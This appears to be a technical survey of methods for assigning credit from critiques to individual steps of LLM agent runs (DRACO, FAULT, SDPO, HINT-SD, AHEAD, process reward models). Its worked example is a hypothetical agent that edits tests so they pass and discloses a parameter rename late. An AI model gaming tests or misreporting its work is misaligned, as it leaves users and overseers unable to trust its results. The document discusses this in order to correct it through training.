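DRACO, Gandhi and colleagues' method, works on whole agent runs. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps in which an agent writes code to do tasks such as accepting all pending payment requests from coworkers and friends. AppWorld has tests that check the result, but DRACO trains without them and uses GPT-5.4 as the judge.

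The agent makes six attempts at each task. The judge proposes pass-or-fail criteria, first from the task alone and then from each attempt, focusing on what went wrong. It merges the proposals into one list and marks every attempt on every criterion as a pass, a fail or not applicable. Criteria that no attempt failed drop out. An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ fails gets the reward $(p-f)/(p+f)$, and GRPO turns the six rewards into advantages as usual.

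In a separate call, the judge receives the numbered steps and the verdicts, and lists the steps that caused each verdict. A step counts if removing or changing it would have altered the verdict. The judge looks for the critical mistake behind a fail or the correct action behind a pass. Setup steps, such as reading documentation, count only if the criterion is about them.

Every pass or fail must cite at least one step, which ensures that each verdict can affect the update. If the verdict concerns something the agent never did, the judge cites the step where the omission mattered most, either the one where the agent should have acted or the last step by which it should have done so. Zhao and colleagues used a similar convention for missing checks. If no step deserves a complaint, the judge can avoid assigning it to one only by overriding the verdict or marking the criterion as not applicable.

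The formula starts with the *quality* of a step. If $p_j$ passed criteria and $f_j$ failed criteria cite step $j$,

$$Q_j = \frac{p_j}{p_j + f_j}$$

A step without citations receives the average quality of the cited steps. The sign of the whole attempt's advantage $A$ then determines each step's *weight*:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0 \\ 1 - Q_j & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

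In an above-average attempt, good steps get the most weight because training is about to reinforce the attempt. In a below-average one, bad steps do. If step $j$ contains $n_j$ tokens and all the steps together contain $N$, every token in step $j$ gets the advantage

$$a_j = A \cdot \frac{N\, w_j}{n_j \sum_k w_k}$$

The sum of $a_j n_j$ over the steps is $A N$, the same total as under GRPO, so DRACO only redistributes credit within an attempt. Because no weight is negative, no step's advantage can have the opposite sign to $A$.

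Dividing by $n_j$ prevents long steps from getting more credit just for being long, but it also gives more credit to each token in a short step. If a 20-token command and a 400-token edit have the same weight, each token in the command gets twenty times as much credit as each token in the edit. The weights also usually rest on little evidence. Half of the steps were cited by at most one criterion, so a single verdict often decides whether a step's quality is 0 or 1.

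Gandhi and colleagues trained versions with and without step credit to see whether the citations helped. They also compared the judge's fresh criteria with a list of 21 criteria fixed before training. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The average also includes two stricter AppWorld scores, which count a scenario only if the agent solves all of its tasks.

| Training signal | AppWorld, normal split | AppWorld, challenge split | Banking conversations | Average |
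|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 | 41.2 |
| AppWorld's own tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 | 51.0 |
| Static criteria, no step credit | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 | 52.7 |
| Static criteria, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 | 52.0 |
| Fresh criteria, no step credit | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 | 53.3 |
| Fresh criteria, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 | 55.7 |

Step credit added 3.2 points on the normal split and 2.4 on average with fresh criteria, but slightly lowered the average with static criteria. Most of this difference comes from the formula, which can favour one step over another only when the same attempt has both passes and fails. The static criteria were general, such as not printing passwords, and the agent soon passed almost all of them. By the last quarter of training, 92% of attempts had nothing to redistribute. The figure for the whole of training was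 76%, compared with 48% with fresh criteria. The static result is therefore weak evidence on whether citing steps is useful, because the citations mostly had no effect.

The 3.2-point gain with fresh criteria is encouraging but rests on one training run per version. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training, so it is unknown how much of the gain a second run would reproduce. They also did not compare the judge's citations with human ones, and they point out that credit on the wrong steps can still improve a policy. A capable judge seems to matter. When the model being trained judged its own attempts, it scored 81.1% on the normal split, no better than with static criteria and no step credit. A simpler version of that self-judge had passed 30% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed.

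### The date-parsing run under both rules

DRACO's rule can use a person's claims instead of the judge's criteria. In the date-parsing run, "the parsing fix is right" is a pass that cites step 3, and "You shouldn't have touched the tests" is a fail that cites step 6. The missing search for callers and the late disclosure are also fails, and the judge could assign both to step 4 under the omission rule.

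Suppose all eight steps are equally long and the run's advantage is −1. Step 3 has quality 1, and steps 4 and 6 have quality 0. The other five steps receive the average of these three values, 1/3. Because the advantage is negative, the weights are 0 for step 3, 1 for steps 4 and 6, and 2/3 for the others, which add up to 16/3. Each step's advantage is then its weight times $-8 \div 16/3 = -1.5$.

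The table shows the result and the advantages the same critique would give if the run had been above average (+1). The last two columns show Text2Grad's rewards applied to whole steps.

| Step | DRACO, run at −1 | DRACO, run at +1 | Text2Grad reward | With later rewards, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 2. Reads the parser | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.77 |
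| 3. Corrects the parsing | 0 | +3.0 | +1 | −0.81 |
| 4. Renames the parameter | −1.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.90 |
| 5. Runs the tests | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 6. Edits three tests | −1.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.00 |
| 7. Reruns the tests | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Reports the changes | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the run at −1, DRACO removes the penalty from the correct fix and divides it between the renaming and the test edits. The five uncited steps keep the −1.0 that GRPO would have given them, because under this rule only praise exempts a step from the penalty. Training therefore still discourages running the tests and reporting honestly, although the user complained about neither.

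If the run is above average, the fix gets three times the usual reinforcement, but the renaming and the test edits get 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. This can happen even to a run that gets mostly complaints. In one attempt traced by Gandhi and colleagues, the agent failed three of five criteria but was still above average because the other attempts at the task were worse. Whether the complaint about the tests makes editing tests less likely therefore depends on how the other attempts went. A user normally comments on only one run, so a developer would also have to apply the user's claims to the other attempts.

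A critique that contains only complaints has no effect on how the reward is divided. Without the praise for step 3, the cited steps have an average quality of 0, the uncited steps are assigned that average, and all eight end up at −1.0. This would be common with real users, whose replies in *The Verification Horizon* were far more often negative than positive. Giving uncited steps a fixed quality of one half would fix the problem. The same complaints would then put steps 4 and 6 at −1.6 and the other six at −0.8.

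The omission rule also allows the judge to assign the late disclosure to step 7, the agent's last chance to mention the renaming before its final report. Steps 4, 6 and 7 would then get −1.33 each, and training would more strongly discourage rerunning the tests.

Text2Grad's rewards do not depend on how the run compares with others. The correct fix earns +1 of its own, and the steps that nobody mentioned earn 0. But PPO does not use these rewards as they stand. It also counts the rewards that come later. With no value function and a discount of 0.95 per step, the total for step 3 is

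$$1 - 0.95 - 0.95^3 \approx -0.81$$

because the renaming follows one step later and the test edits three steps later. The praise has raised the total from −1.81, but training would still discourage the fix.

A good value function changes this. Suppose that on tasks like this one the agent always goes on to rename the parameter and edit the tests, whatever it did in step 3. Suppose also that it gets the fix right half of the time and that a wrong fix earns −1. Before step 3, the expected reward for the fix is 0 and the expected total for what follows is −1.81. The actual total of −0.81 is one point higher than expected, so with $\lambda = 1$ step 3 gets an advantage of +1. If the renaming was a rare lapse instead, the value function doesn't predict it and part of the penalty lowers step 3's advantage in this run, although such accidents average out over many runs. This approach requires a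 value function that can predict careless edits many steps ahead, while Text2Grad's only had to predict rewards to the end of a single answer.

The unit of discounting matters too. Text2Grad discounts by token, and at a factor of 0.95 a signal halves about every 14 tokens. In an agent run with hundreds of tokens per step, the penalty for the renaming would barely affect step 3, and the penalty for a visible failure would not reach the mistake that caused it. The rewards would therefore have to be placed at the right steps from the start.

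Neither formula conveys that the agent should have looked for callers, the part of the critique that training with written hints is meant to keep.

### Dividing up a single rating

Some claims, such as "I can't merge this", are about the result and don't identify a step. In Bayes' rule, such a claim has about the same likelihood for every step, so the model has to assign it based on its own assessment of the run. Research on dialogue has studied even less detailed feedback, where a person rates a whole conversation with one number.

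Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, trained a reward function $r_\theta$ to score each turn so that the scores add up to the session's rating $R$. It minimizes

$$\Big(R - \sum_t r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

where $s_t$ is the conversation so far and $a_t$ is the next thing the speaker said. Many different sets of scores have the same total, so they added another clue. The conversations were video calls, and a hand-written rule gave a turn 1 if the listener's face then showed a positive expression and 0 otherwise. The reward function had to fit both the rating and the faces.

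*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) replaces the hand-written rule with a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the transcript and the rating, and is instructed to give each of the speaker's turns a positive, negative or zero share so that the shares add up to the rating. In one variant, the transcript also describes the listener's voice, gaze and expression. A small reward model learns to predict the shares from the text alone, and PPO then trains Llama 2 on the reward model's scores. The ratings came from a collection of 1,656 conversations that averaged 31 minutes and 159 turns. These are closer in length to an agent's session than anything Text2Grad used.

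Crowd workers read responses from eight sources and chose the one they would most like to talk to again. They picked the untrained model 16% of the time, the version that used the transcript alone 20%, the version with described reactions 21%, and the older method with the hand-written rule 23%. The prompt did nearly as well as the rule without having to be designed around faces.

It is less clear whether the shares landed on the right turns. With the transcript alone, the sum of the reward model's scores matched the session's rating with about a seventh of the squared error of the best earlier method. But its average score was only 0.001 lower when the listener looked pleased than when they didn't. By the same measure, scores were 0.012 higher for the version with described reactions and 0.063 higher for the older method, which was trained directly on faces. A listener's expression is only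 a rough guide to what made a conversation go well, but this shows that scores can match the total closely and still have almost no relation to the only local clue available. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* also reports that small changes in the prompt's wording can shift the shares considerably, and each version was trained only once.

### FAULT: penalties only for verified errors

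Before Text2Grad trains its reward model, a program removes any span that does not appear word for word in the response. DRACO has no such check on the steps its judge cites. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a check of this kind to agent runs. After each attempt, the agent's own model receives the run and whether it succeeded, then lists the errors it finds. Each entry gives the kind of error, the step number and an exact quotation from the step. A program discards any entry whose quotation does not appear in that step. The model learned to write these diagnoses from examples by GPT-5.6 Sol before reinforcement learning began.

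The check is easy to run but weak. It accepted 95.4% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 14,484 entries. A matching quotation proves that the words occur at the cited step, which rules out invented evidence, but not that the step was a mistake. On 200 held-out runs, the model placed the main error within two steps of the reference only 48% of the time, below the 60% target Zhu and colleagues had set.

FAULT also estimates how much each kind of error should cost. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and fits a statistical model of which errors go with failure. The kind most strongly linked to failure gets a price of 1, and kinds with no such link get 0. If an attempt of $T$ steps contains $n_k$ verified errors of kind $k$, at price $w_k$, its total penalty is

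$$P = \mu \cdot \mathrm{clip}\Big(\sum_k w_k \frac{n_k}{T},\; 0,\; 1\Big)$$

where $\mu$ sets the overall strength. FAULT divides $P$ among the cited steps in proportion to the prices of their errors and subtracts each share from that step's reward. A cap keeps the penalty smaller than the gap between success and failure, so a step in a successful attempt still scores higher than one in a failed attempt.

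If all three complaints about the date-parsing run had a weight of 1, the total would be $0.375\mu$, with $0.25\mu$ assigned to step 4 for its two complaints and $0.125\mu$ to step 6 for its one. DRACO treats the two steps alike because its quality score depends on the proportion of fails, not their number.

FAULT's penalties suit errors that make the agent fail its task, but they suit a person's objections less well. For example, if the grader accepts edited tests, editing them may have no link to failure. FAULT would then give "you shouldn't have touched the tests" a penalty of 0, and the complaint would have no effect. The critic would have to set the penalty for conduct that the outcome does not measure.

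FAULT does well in the settings it was designed for. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with at most 30 steps per attempt, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with FAULT solved 91.0% of new tasks. From the same starting point, GRPO reached 71.6%, and GiGPO, which compares what happened when several attempts passed through the same situation, reached 80.6%. Part of the benefit comes from groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, but FAULT's penalties still differ between the attempts. The penalties gave a usable signal in 95% of groups, against 41% for GRPO. When every attempt in a group succeeds, the equal outcomes cancel out and the cited steps get negative advantages.

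Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the penalties fell on the right steps, which Gandhi and colleagues did not do for DRACO. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed attempts and marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT's largest penalty fell on exactly that step in 82 attempts (27%), and GiGPO's in 21 (7%). The researchers also ranked the steps of each attempt by penalty and averaged one divided by the marked step's rank, allowing an error of one step. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and a random order 0.266, where 1 means that the marked step always comes first. Both comparisons rely on one model's opinion of which step to mark.

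An earlier version of FAULT spread each attempt's penalty over all of its steps and solved 77.6% of the ALFWorld tasks. Penalizing only the cited steps may explain the later version's 13-point gain, but so may the earlier version's different penalty scale and its failure while fitting the prices.

The comparison across tasks is more suggestive. From the same starting point, FAULT scored 10.4 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld and 5.0 points higher on WebShop, a shopping task with at most 15 steps. It scored 2.7 points lower on questions that the agent answered in at most four steps. Zhu and colleagues argue that with so few steps, the final reward is already close to the step that went wrong.

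## Placing the critique as a hint at the step it concerns

*Self-distillation* can teach an agent to take the better action named in a critique, such as looking for callers before renaming a parameter. The trainer inserts the critique into the model's context just before an action, measures how this changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the critique.

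In most of this research, the hints come from models or error messages. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses messages from real users, but those users were talking to a chatbot, not reviewing a long agent trajectory.

### How a remark becomes a training signal

Hübotter and colleagues call their version self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. One model plays two roles. The *student* sees only the task, and the *teacher* is the same model with feedback added to its prompt. Training then works like this:

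1. The student attempts the task and writes an answer $y$.
2. A test, an error message or a judge supplies feedback $f$ on the answer.
3. The trainer runs the teacher over the answer that the student has already written. The teacher writes nothing new, but at each position it gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's.

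The loss adds up the gap between the two over all positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \bar\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The bar means that the trainer holds the teacher fixed and updates only the student. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different.

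Hübotter and colleagues show that the gradient of this loss is a policy gradient in which each possible token $v$ has the advantage

$$A_t(v) = \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token's advantage is its log-probability with the hint minus its log-probability without it. A token that the hint makes more likely gets a positive advantage, even in a failed attempt, and the advantage does not depend on how other attempts went.

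In one example, the task was to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model's answer used `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Adding that feedback to the prompt changed the model's probabilities almost only at the few tokens that set the end of the range. Nobody had marked those tokens, so the attribution came from the model's ordinary text prediction.

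On competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. Hübotter and colleagues also tried averaging the advantages over each answer, which removes all information about location. This version scored between GRPO and full SDPO, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback and part from placing it within the answer. SDPO also needs a model that can interpret feedback, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

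### The renaming as a worked example

Suppose the trainer inserts a hint before step 4 of the date-parsing run: "Before renaming a public parameter, search for the code that calls the function." To keep the arithmetic short, assume each action is a single token and the agent has only three to choose from. The probabilities are invented.

| Action at step 4 | Without the hint | With the hint | Advantage | Push on the action's score |
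|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename at once | 0.70 | 0.15 | −1.54 | −0.42 |
| Search for callers | 0.10 | 0.70 | +1.95 | +0.29 |
| Run the tests first | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.29 | +0.13 |

The loss at this step is 0.94. The last column shows how strongly, and in which direction, one update pushes each action's *logit*, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For an action with probability $p$ and advantage $A$, the push is $p\,(A + 0.94)$. The search gets the largest positive push even though the agent never searched, which none of the reward formulas could achieve. Running the tests also becomes slightly more likely at first, because the probability taken from the renaming is spread over the other actions. Later updates would lower the probability of running the tests to the teacher's 0.15.

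A variant that takes less compute calculates the advantage only for the action that the agent took. It would apply −1.54 to the renaming and nothing to the alternatives. The pushes would then be −0.46 for renaming, +0.15 for searching and +0.31 for running the tests. Running the tests would get a larger push than searching only because it was more likely to begin with. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two variants agree on average over many samples, but a user comments on a single run, where they can differ greatly.

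Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *OpenClaw-RL*, a system that trains agents while people use them. Their agent needed an average of 31.0 sessions to learn what simulated users wanted when training used only the sampled tokens, and 10.3 when it used the four most likely tokens at each position.

Real actions span many tokens, and an agent usually writes some reasoning first. If the reasoning in step 4 already contains a plan to rename the parameter, that plan is also in the teacher's context, and the hint may barely change the command that follows. In that case, the correction has to change the reasoning.

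A complaint about consequences also needs rewording before it can serve as a hint. "Our plugins will break now" is a fair complaint about step 4, but as a hint it reveals that plugins use the function. The teacher could then keep the function's name without searching, and the student would learn to act on a fact it had no way of knowing. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of leak. The advice to search for callers is safer because an agent can follow it using only what it knows at step 4.

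### Where the hint goes

SDPO was built for single answers. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extended it to agents for comparison with its own method, which reads the whole run before choosing where to place hints. The extended SDPO, HINT-SD, OpenClaw-RL and Cursor's Composer 2.5 offer four ways to decide where hints go.

| Method | The hint | Position | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
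| SDPO, extended to agents | A model's comment on the whole run | Before the first action | Every step |
| OpenClaw-RL | A correction found in the next user reply or tool output | The step just before that reply or output | That step |
| Composer 2.5 | A short reminder about the desired behaviour | A chosen message | That message |
| HINT-SD | Corrections written after reading the full failed run | Before each selected step | Up to three steps |

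A hint at the start affects every later comparison. The advice to search for callers would raise the probability of searching at step 1, before the agent has read the failing test. After step 4, the teacher is also scoring a run in which the renaming has already happened. Yeo and colleagues argue that differences at these later steps mostly reflect this accumulated mismatch, not the correction the feedback was meant to make.

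In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model reads the reply after each step, votes on whether the step was good, and decides whether the reply contains a usable correction. One example, "you should have checked the file first", closely resembles the user's complaint about callers. The judge condenses such a reply into a hint for that step, and training combines the hint with the judge's vote. In the test with simulated users, this combination took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for votes alone and 29.7 for hints alone.

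Those users were language models playing people with simple preferences, such as a student who did not want homework to look AI-written and a teacher who wanted warm comments. Complaints based on such preferences concern the reply the user has just read, so the rule put the hint in the right place.

The rule fails when an error surfaces late. In the date-parsing run, the renaming causes no visible failure until the agent runs the tests at step 5, so the judge would look for the fault in the decision to run the tests. The user's critique arrives after step 8, so the rule would attach all of it to the final report. With "you should have checked who calls the function" in its context at step 8, the teacher might well start searching instead of reporting, and training would then make the honest report less likely.

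The training signal can similarly land on the wrong part of a single step. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) examined turns in which a customer-service agent had called the wrong tool. When the teacher was given the environment's error message, the signal fell more on the arguments of the call. A written diagnosis shifted the signal toward the tool's name, which received 38% of it, while 9% fell on the arguments and the rest on the reasoning.

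Showing the teacher more of what happened later does not solve the problem by itself. Li and colleagues tested several kinds of hindsight on the household tasks in ALFWorld. Agents solved 90.0% of the tasks when the teacher saw only the immediate response to each action, and 83.1% when it saw the rest of the run. When the teacher saw a summary of the run instead, they solved 86.7% with a strong judge's summary and 76.4% with a weak judge's. Household tasks suit immediate feedback because a wrong action often produces the message "Nothing happens" straight away. The result is therefore less informative about delayed errors, such as a renaming that breaks something three steps later, but it suggests that raw later events are a poor substitute for a diagnosis.

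*TurnSight* looks ahead by several distances and keeps a signal only where the judgements agree in direction. That should remove noise, but it would presumably also remove the signal for some real errors that become visible only at the longest distance.

Cursor inserts a hint at the message it wants to change and trains only on that turn. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools, so the teacher gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid tool a higher one. Cursor applied the method to behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but does not explain how it chooses the messages. A program could find the bad tool call by looking for the error, but a confusing explanation produces no error to look for.

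### Selecting steps after reading the whole run

HINT-SD makes choosing the steps a separate task. After a failed run, a slowly updated copy of the agent's own model reads the full record and lists up to three steps where the agent went wrong, each with a correction of a sentence or two. The trainer inserts each correction just before its step and applies the self-distillation loss only to the listed steps.

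In one case, a user asked the agent to book a flight, buy travel insurance and retrieve the invoice. The agent never booked the flight, then used an invented booking number for everything that followed. A comment on the whole run identified the missing booking as the single cause. HINT-SD placed one correction at turn 4, where the agent should have booked the flight, and others at turns 5 and 7, where it used the invented number. A critique of an omission needs to specify both the missing action and where it belonged, as the correction at turn 4 does.

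Yeo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the tool-calling tasks of BFCL v3 and on AppWorld. The scores are success rates averaged over four attempts per task.

| Training method | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.94 | 5.98 |
| GRPO | 31.56 | 7.49 |
| SDPO, hint before the whole run | 30.78 | 9.74 |
| OpenClaw-RL, hint from the next response | 28.28 | 7.65 |
| HINT-SD, first error only | 36.25 | 16.54 |
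| HINT-SD, up to three errors | 41.88 | 18.46 |

The margins are large compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had standard deviations below one point. HINT-SD was also faster than OpenClaw-RL, taking 37 seconds per training update instead of 85, because it does not require judging every turn. But the methods differ in the text of their hints as well as the position, since advice about one action is more specific than a comment on a whole run. The results in this table do not show how much each difference contributes.

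In a second experiment, Yeo and colleagues tested the same feedback in two positions. For each failed run, a model wrote one piece of feedback and named its target step. They put this feedback at the start of a fresh attempt and, separately, replayed the failed run up to the target step and inserted it there. They compared each version with an attempt from the same starting point without feedback. On BFCL v3, feedback at the start raised the success rate by 2.68 points, and feedback at the target step raised it by 8.67. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.44 and 2.16 points.

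This is the most direct evidence that placement matters, though the comparison favours the target step because the model wrote the feedback for that step. Advice such as "use `login_result` from the previous step" means little before the run has begun, and in a fresh attempt the agent may never reach the same situation. The experiment also doesn't test placing the feedback at a nearby wrong step, which is the mistake a misread critique would cause. It measures how well the agent acts while it can see the hint, and the main table gives only indirect evidence on whether training preserves that benefit.

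To check HINT-SD's choice of steps, Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read 631 failed BFCL runs and mark the turns that contributed to failure. It judged 90.7% of the 765 turns HINT-SD selected to be relevant. For explicit errors, such as failed tool calls, 85.4% of the selected turns exactly matched a turn that GPT-5.4-mini had marked independently, compared with 57.4% for errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. Counting turns that were one apart as matches raised these rates to 92.6% and 85.1%.

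The exact-match figure for reasoning errors is more relevant to critiques, because people can already find failed tool calls with a search. But it only measures agreement between two models, which may share blind spots. The looser criterion is easy to meet, because nine-tenths of the selected turns were among the first ten and a window of three turns covers much of that range.

The quality of the reader mattered in these experiments. When GPT-5.4-mini chose the steps and wrote the corrections, the BFCL score rose from 41.88 to 48.59. But in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026), a 20-billion-parameter model answering financial questions reached 72.19% whether it used its own hints or those of a model six times its size. The paper's explanation is that a 4-billion-parameter model often cannot find its own error, while a 20-billion-parameter one usually can. If so, a human critique would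 help small models mostly by pointing out errors, and larger ones mainly by stating preferences they could not have inferred.

One can also choose steps without asking a model to name them. *ReSAIL* (2026) trains only on the 5% of steps where extra information changes the model's predictions most. This beat training on a random 5% by 12.5 points on familiar tasks and 11.5 on unfamiliar ones, while training on the least sensitive steps did worse than training on random ones. To apply this to a critique, one could insert a claim before every step and keep the steps where the model's probabilities change. But a large change shows only that the claim would affect what the agent does there. For instance, the complaint about the tests could also change the probabilities at steps 5 and 7, where the agent only ran them.

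In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), software agents learned more from a hint at the start of a run than from one in the middle, which seems to count against placing a hint at the step it concerns. However, that method uses the hint to guide the agent through a new run, so a late hint cannot prevent early mistakes. In a recorded run, the early steps have already happened, and the trainer can insert a hint before any of them.

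### When the hint and the reward disagree

Self-distillation without a careful choice of steps has performed poorly on agent tasks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SDPO with the immediate response to each action as its hint reached 33.3% on ALFWorld and 0% on the shopping task WebShop, while GRPO reached 75.3% and 64.1%. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that SDPO scored 2.3 points below GRPO on customer-service tasks and 7.1 points below on AppWorld. They got better results by also training the model to predict the environment's responses. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) also found that direct self-distillation did worse than GRPO for agents that search the web.

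Several groups have responded by letting the reward decide the direction of every update and the hint only its size. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AHEAD*, give the teacher the environment's response at every step of a failed run. At steps that a language model identifies as critical errors, they add a written correction. If $\delta$ is the log-probability difference for a token and $A$ is the run's GRPO advantage, the token receives

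$$\tilde A = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda w\big], \qquad w = \mathrm{clip}\big(e^{\,\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\delta},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\big)$$

where $\lambda$ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero during training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, AHEAD solved 94.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.6% of WebShop tasks. The figures for GRPO, which Jin and colleagues took from an earlier paper, were 81.2% and 72.6%.

Under this formula, a hint carrying a person's objection can change a token's advantage by at most 10%, because $w$ stays between 0.8 and 1.2 and $\lambda$ never exceeds 0.5. For the renaming, where $\delta = -1.54$, an advantage of −1 in a failed run becomes −1.1. In a successful run, the formula would lower an advantage of +1 only to +0.9, so training would still reinforce the renaming. But AHEAD leaves successful runs unchanged, so a complaint about a run that passed its tests would have no effect.

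That caution makes sense when the reward measures everything that matters and the hint only helps assign credit to steps. If a critique concerns conduct the reward doesn't measure, the hint must be able to outweigh the reward at its step. Cursor's method allows this because it adds the self-distillation loss for the chosen turn to the ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Cursor has published no comparison of the model with and without these hints, so their effect on Composer 2.5 is unknown.

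### Praise without quotation

A remark placed at the right step can still push in the wrong direction, as Kara and Ersoy found in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*. In that study, step-by-step feedback suppressed errors, while a reference solution suppressed even correct work. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 attempts at each. Accuracy was 35.83% (129 of 360 attempts) with the step-by-step critique, 30.56% (110) with the reference solution and 19.72% (71) with GRPO. They chose each method's best checkpoint on the same 30 problems, so the gap between the two kinds of feedback could partly be luck.

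The critique that did so well was a corrected copy of the student's work, written by a larger model with access to the reference solution. The model copied the student's correct steps word for word. At the first error, it wrote the correct step in the student's style without repeating the wrong one, and then finished the solution. Kara and Ersoy settled on this format after two simpler ones failed.

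The first failure came from critiques that approved a step without repeating it. When the critique of a correct solution contained only remarks like "This step is correct", the advantages were slightly negative across the whole solution. The advantage compares the probability of the student's exact words with and without the feedback. A bare approval doesn't repeat those words, so the teacher can shift probability to other wordings of the same step, and training then discourages correct reasoning.

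Quoting a wrong step and then correcting it caused the opposite failure. The advantages on the wrong step became strongly positive, because the quotation made the step's words more likely and the correction came too late to undo this. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is *induction heads*, parts of a language model that continue a repeated passage the way it continued the first time. Hübotter and colleagues saw a related effect on programming problems. When they put the student's own attempt into the teacher's prompt, the teacher's answers produced the same output as the attempt 30.0% of the time, up from 10.1%, and the trained student's accuracy fell from 48.3% to 44.5%.

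People rarely quote the agent's output when they comment on its run. For example, a user might approve step 3 by writing "The parsing fix is right" without repeating any of the code. Placed as a hint before step 3, that comment could lower the probability of the code the user liked, since there are many ways to write a correct parser. A program could paste the code from step 3 into the hint, but then the code would become more likely mostly because the model could copy it, not because the user approved of it. If the program attributed the praise to step 4 by mistake and pasted the renaming from that step, training would reinforce the renaming. It seems safer to turn praise into a positive reward, as Text2Grad does, and to use hints only for complaints.

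A complaint such as "You shouldn't have touched the tests" has the advantage of not quoting the edits it criticizes. But it also leaves out the better action at step 6, restoring the old parameter name, so someone would have to add that. It is uncertain how far any of this carries over to agents. Kara and Ersoy worked with one small model on mathematics, and they illustrate the two failures with plots of individual solutions instead of counting how often they occur.

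### Learning from what users write next

Kleine Buening and colleagues provide the main evidence that self-distillation can work with ordinary human prose. They took 14,000 real conversations with chatbots, which gave about 50,000 replies followed by another message from the user. They used that message, unedited, as the hint for the reply before it. No model extracted a correction or scored the reply.

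An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every reported benchmark. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its accuracy at following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding questions. The conversations came from a collection filtered for signs of feedback. With a random sample instead, the larger model's gains shrank, and its score on the difficult questions fell slightly.

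The method treats whatever the user writes next as evidence about the previous reply. In one example, a user received a draft email and then asked for a formal version, and training lowered the probability of informal words such as "Hey". This helps if the user always wants formal emails, but the request may equally have been a new idea. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer a model towards evasive or unsafe answers this way, because the method does not distinguish good-faith corrections from manipulation.

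Irrelevant messages did little harm in the examples examined. When the user followed the request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages on the email were close to zero. A remark unrelated to a step barely changes the probabilities there, which helps guard against misattribution.

The safeguard is much weaker within a single agent run, where the wrong step usually has something in common with the right one. For example, if the trainer puts the user's remark about the last message at step 8, the probabilities could change a great deal, possibly most for the words where the agent told the user what it had done.

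## Process reward models for agents

A written critique covers one run, but an agent in training makes thousands of runs that nobody reads. A *process reward model* can extend a judgement to those runs. It takes the task and the trajectory up to a given step and outputs a score for that step. Developers use the scores to choose among finished runs, pick the agent's next action from several candidates, or reward individual steps during training.

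### How to train one

The earliest process reward models scored solutions to math problems, using labels supplied by people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer. Feedback on final answers was enough to get answers right, but feedback on steps helped when the reasoning also had to be sound. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first step that was wrong or that had to be revised to reach the correct solution. They labelled the steps before it as correct and the steps after it as incorrect.

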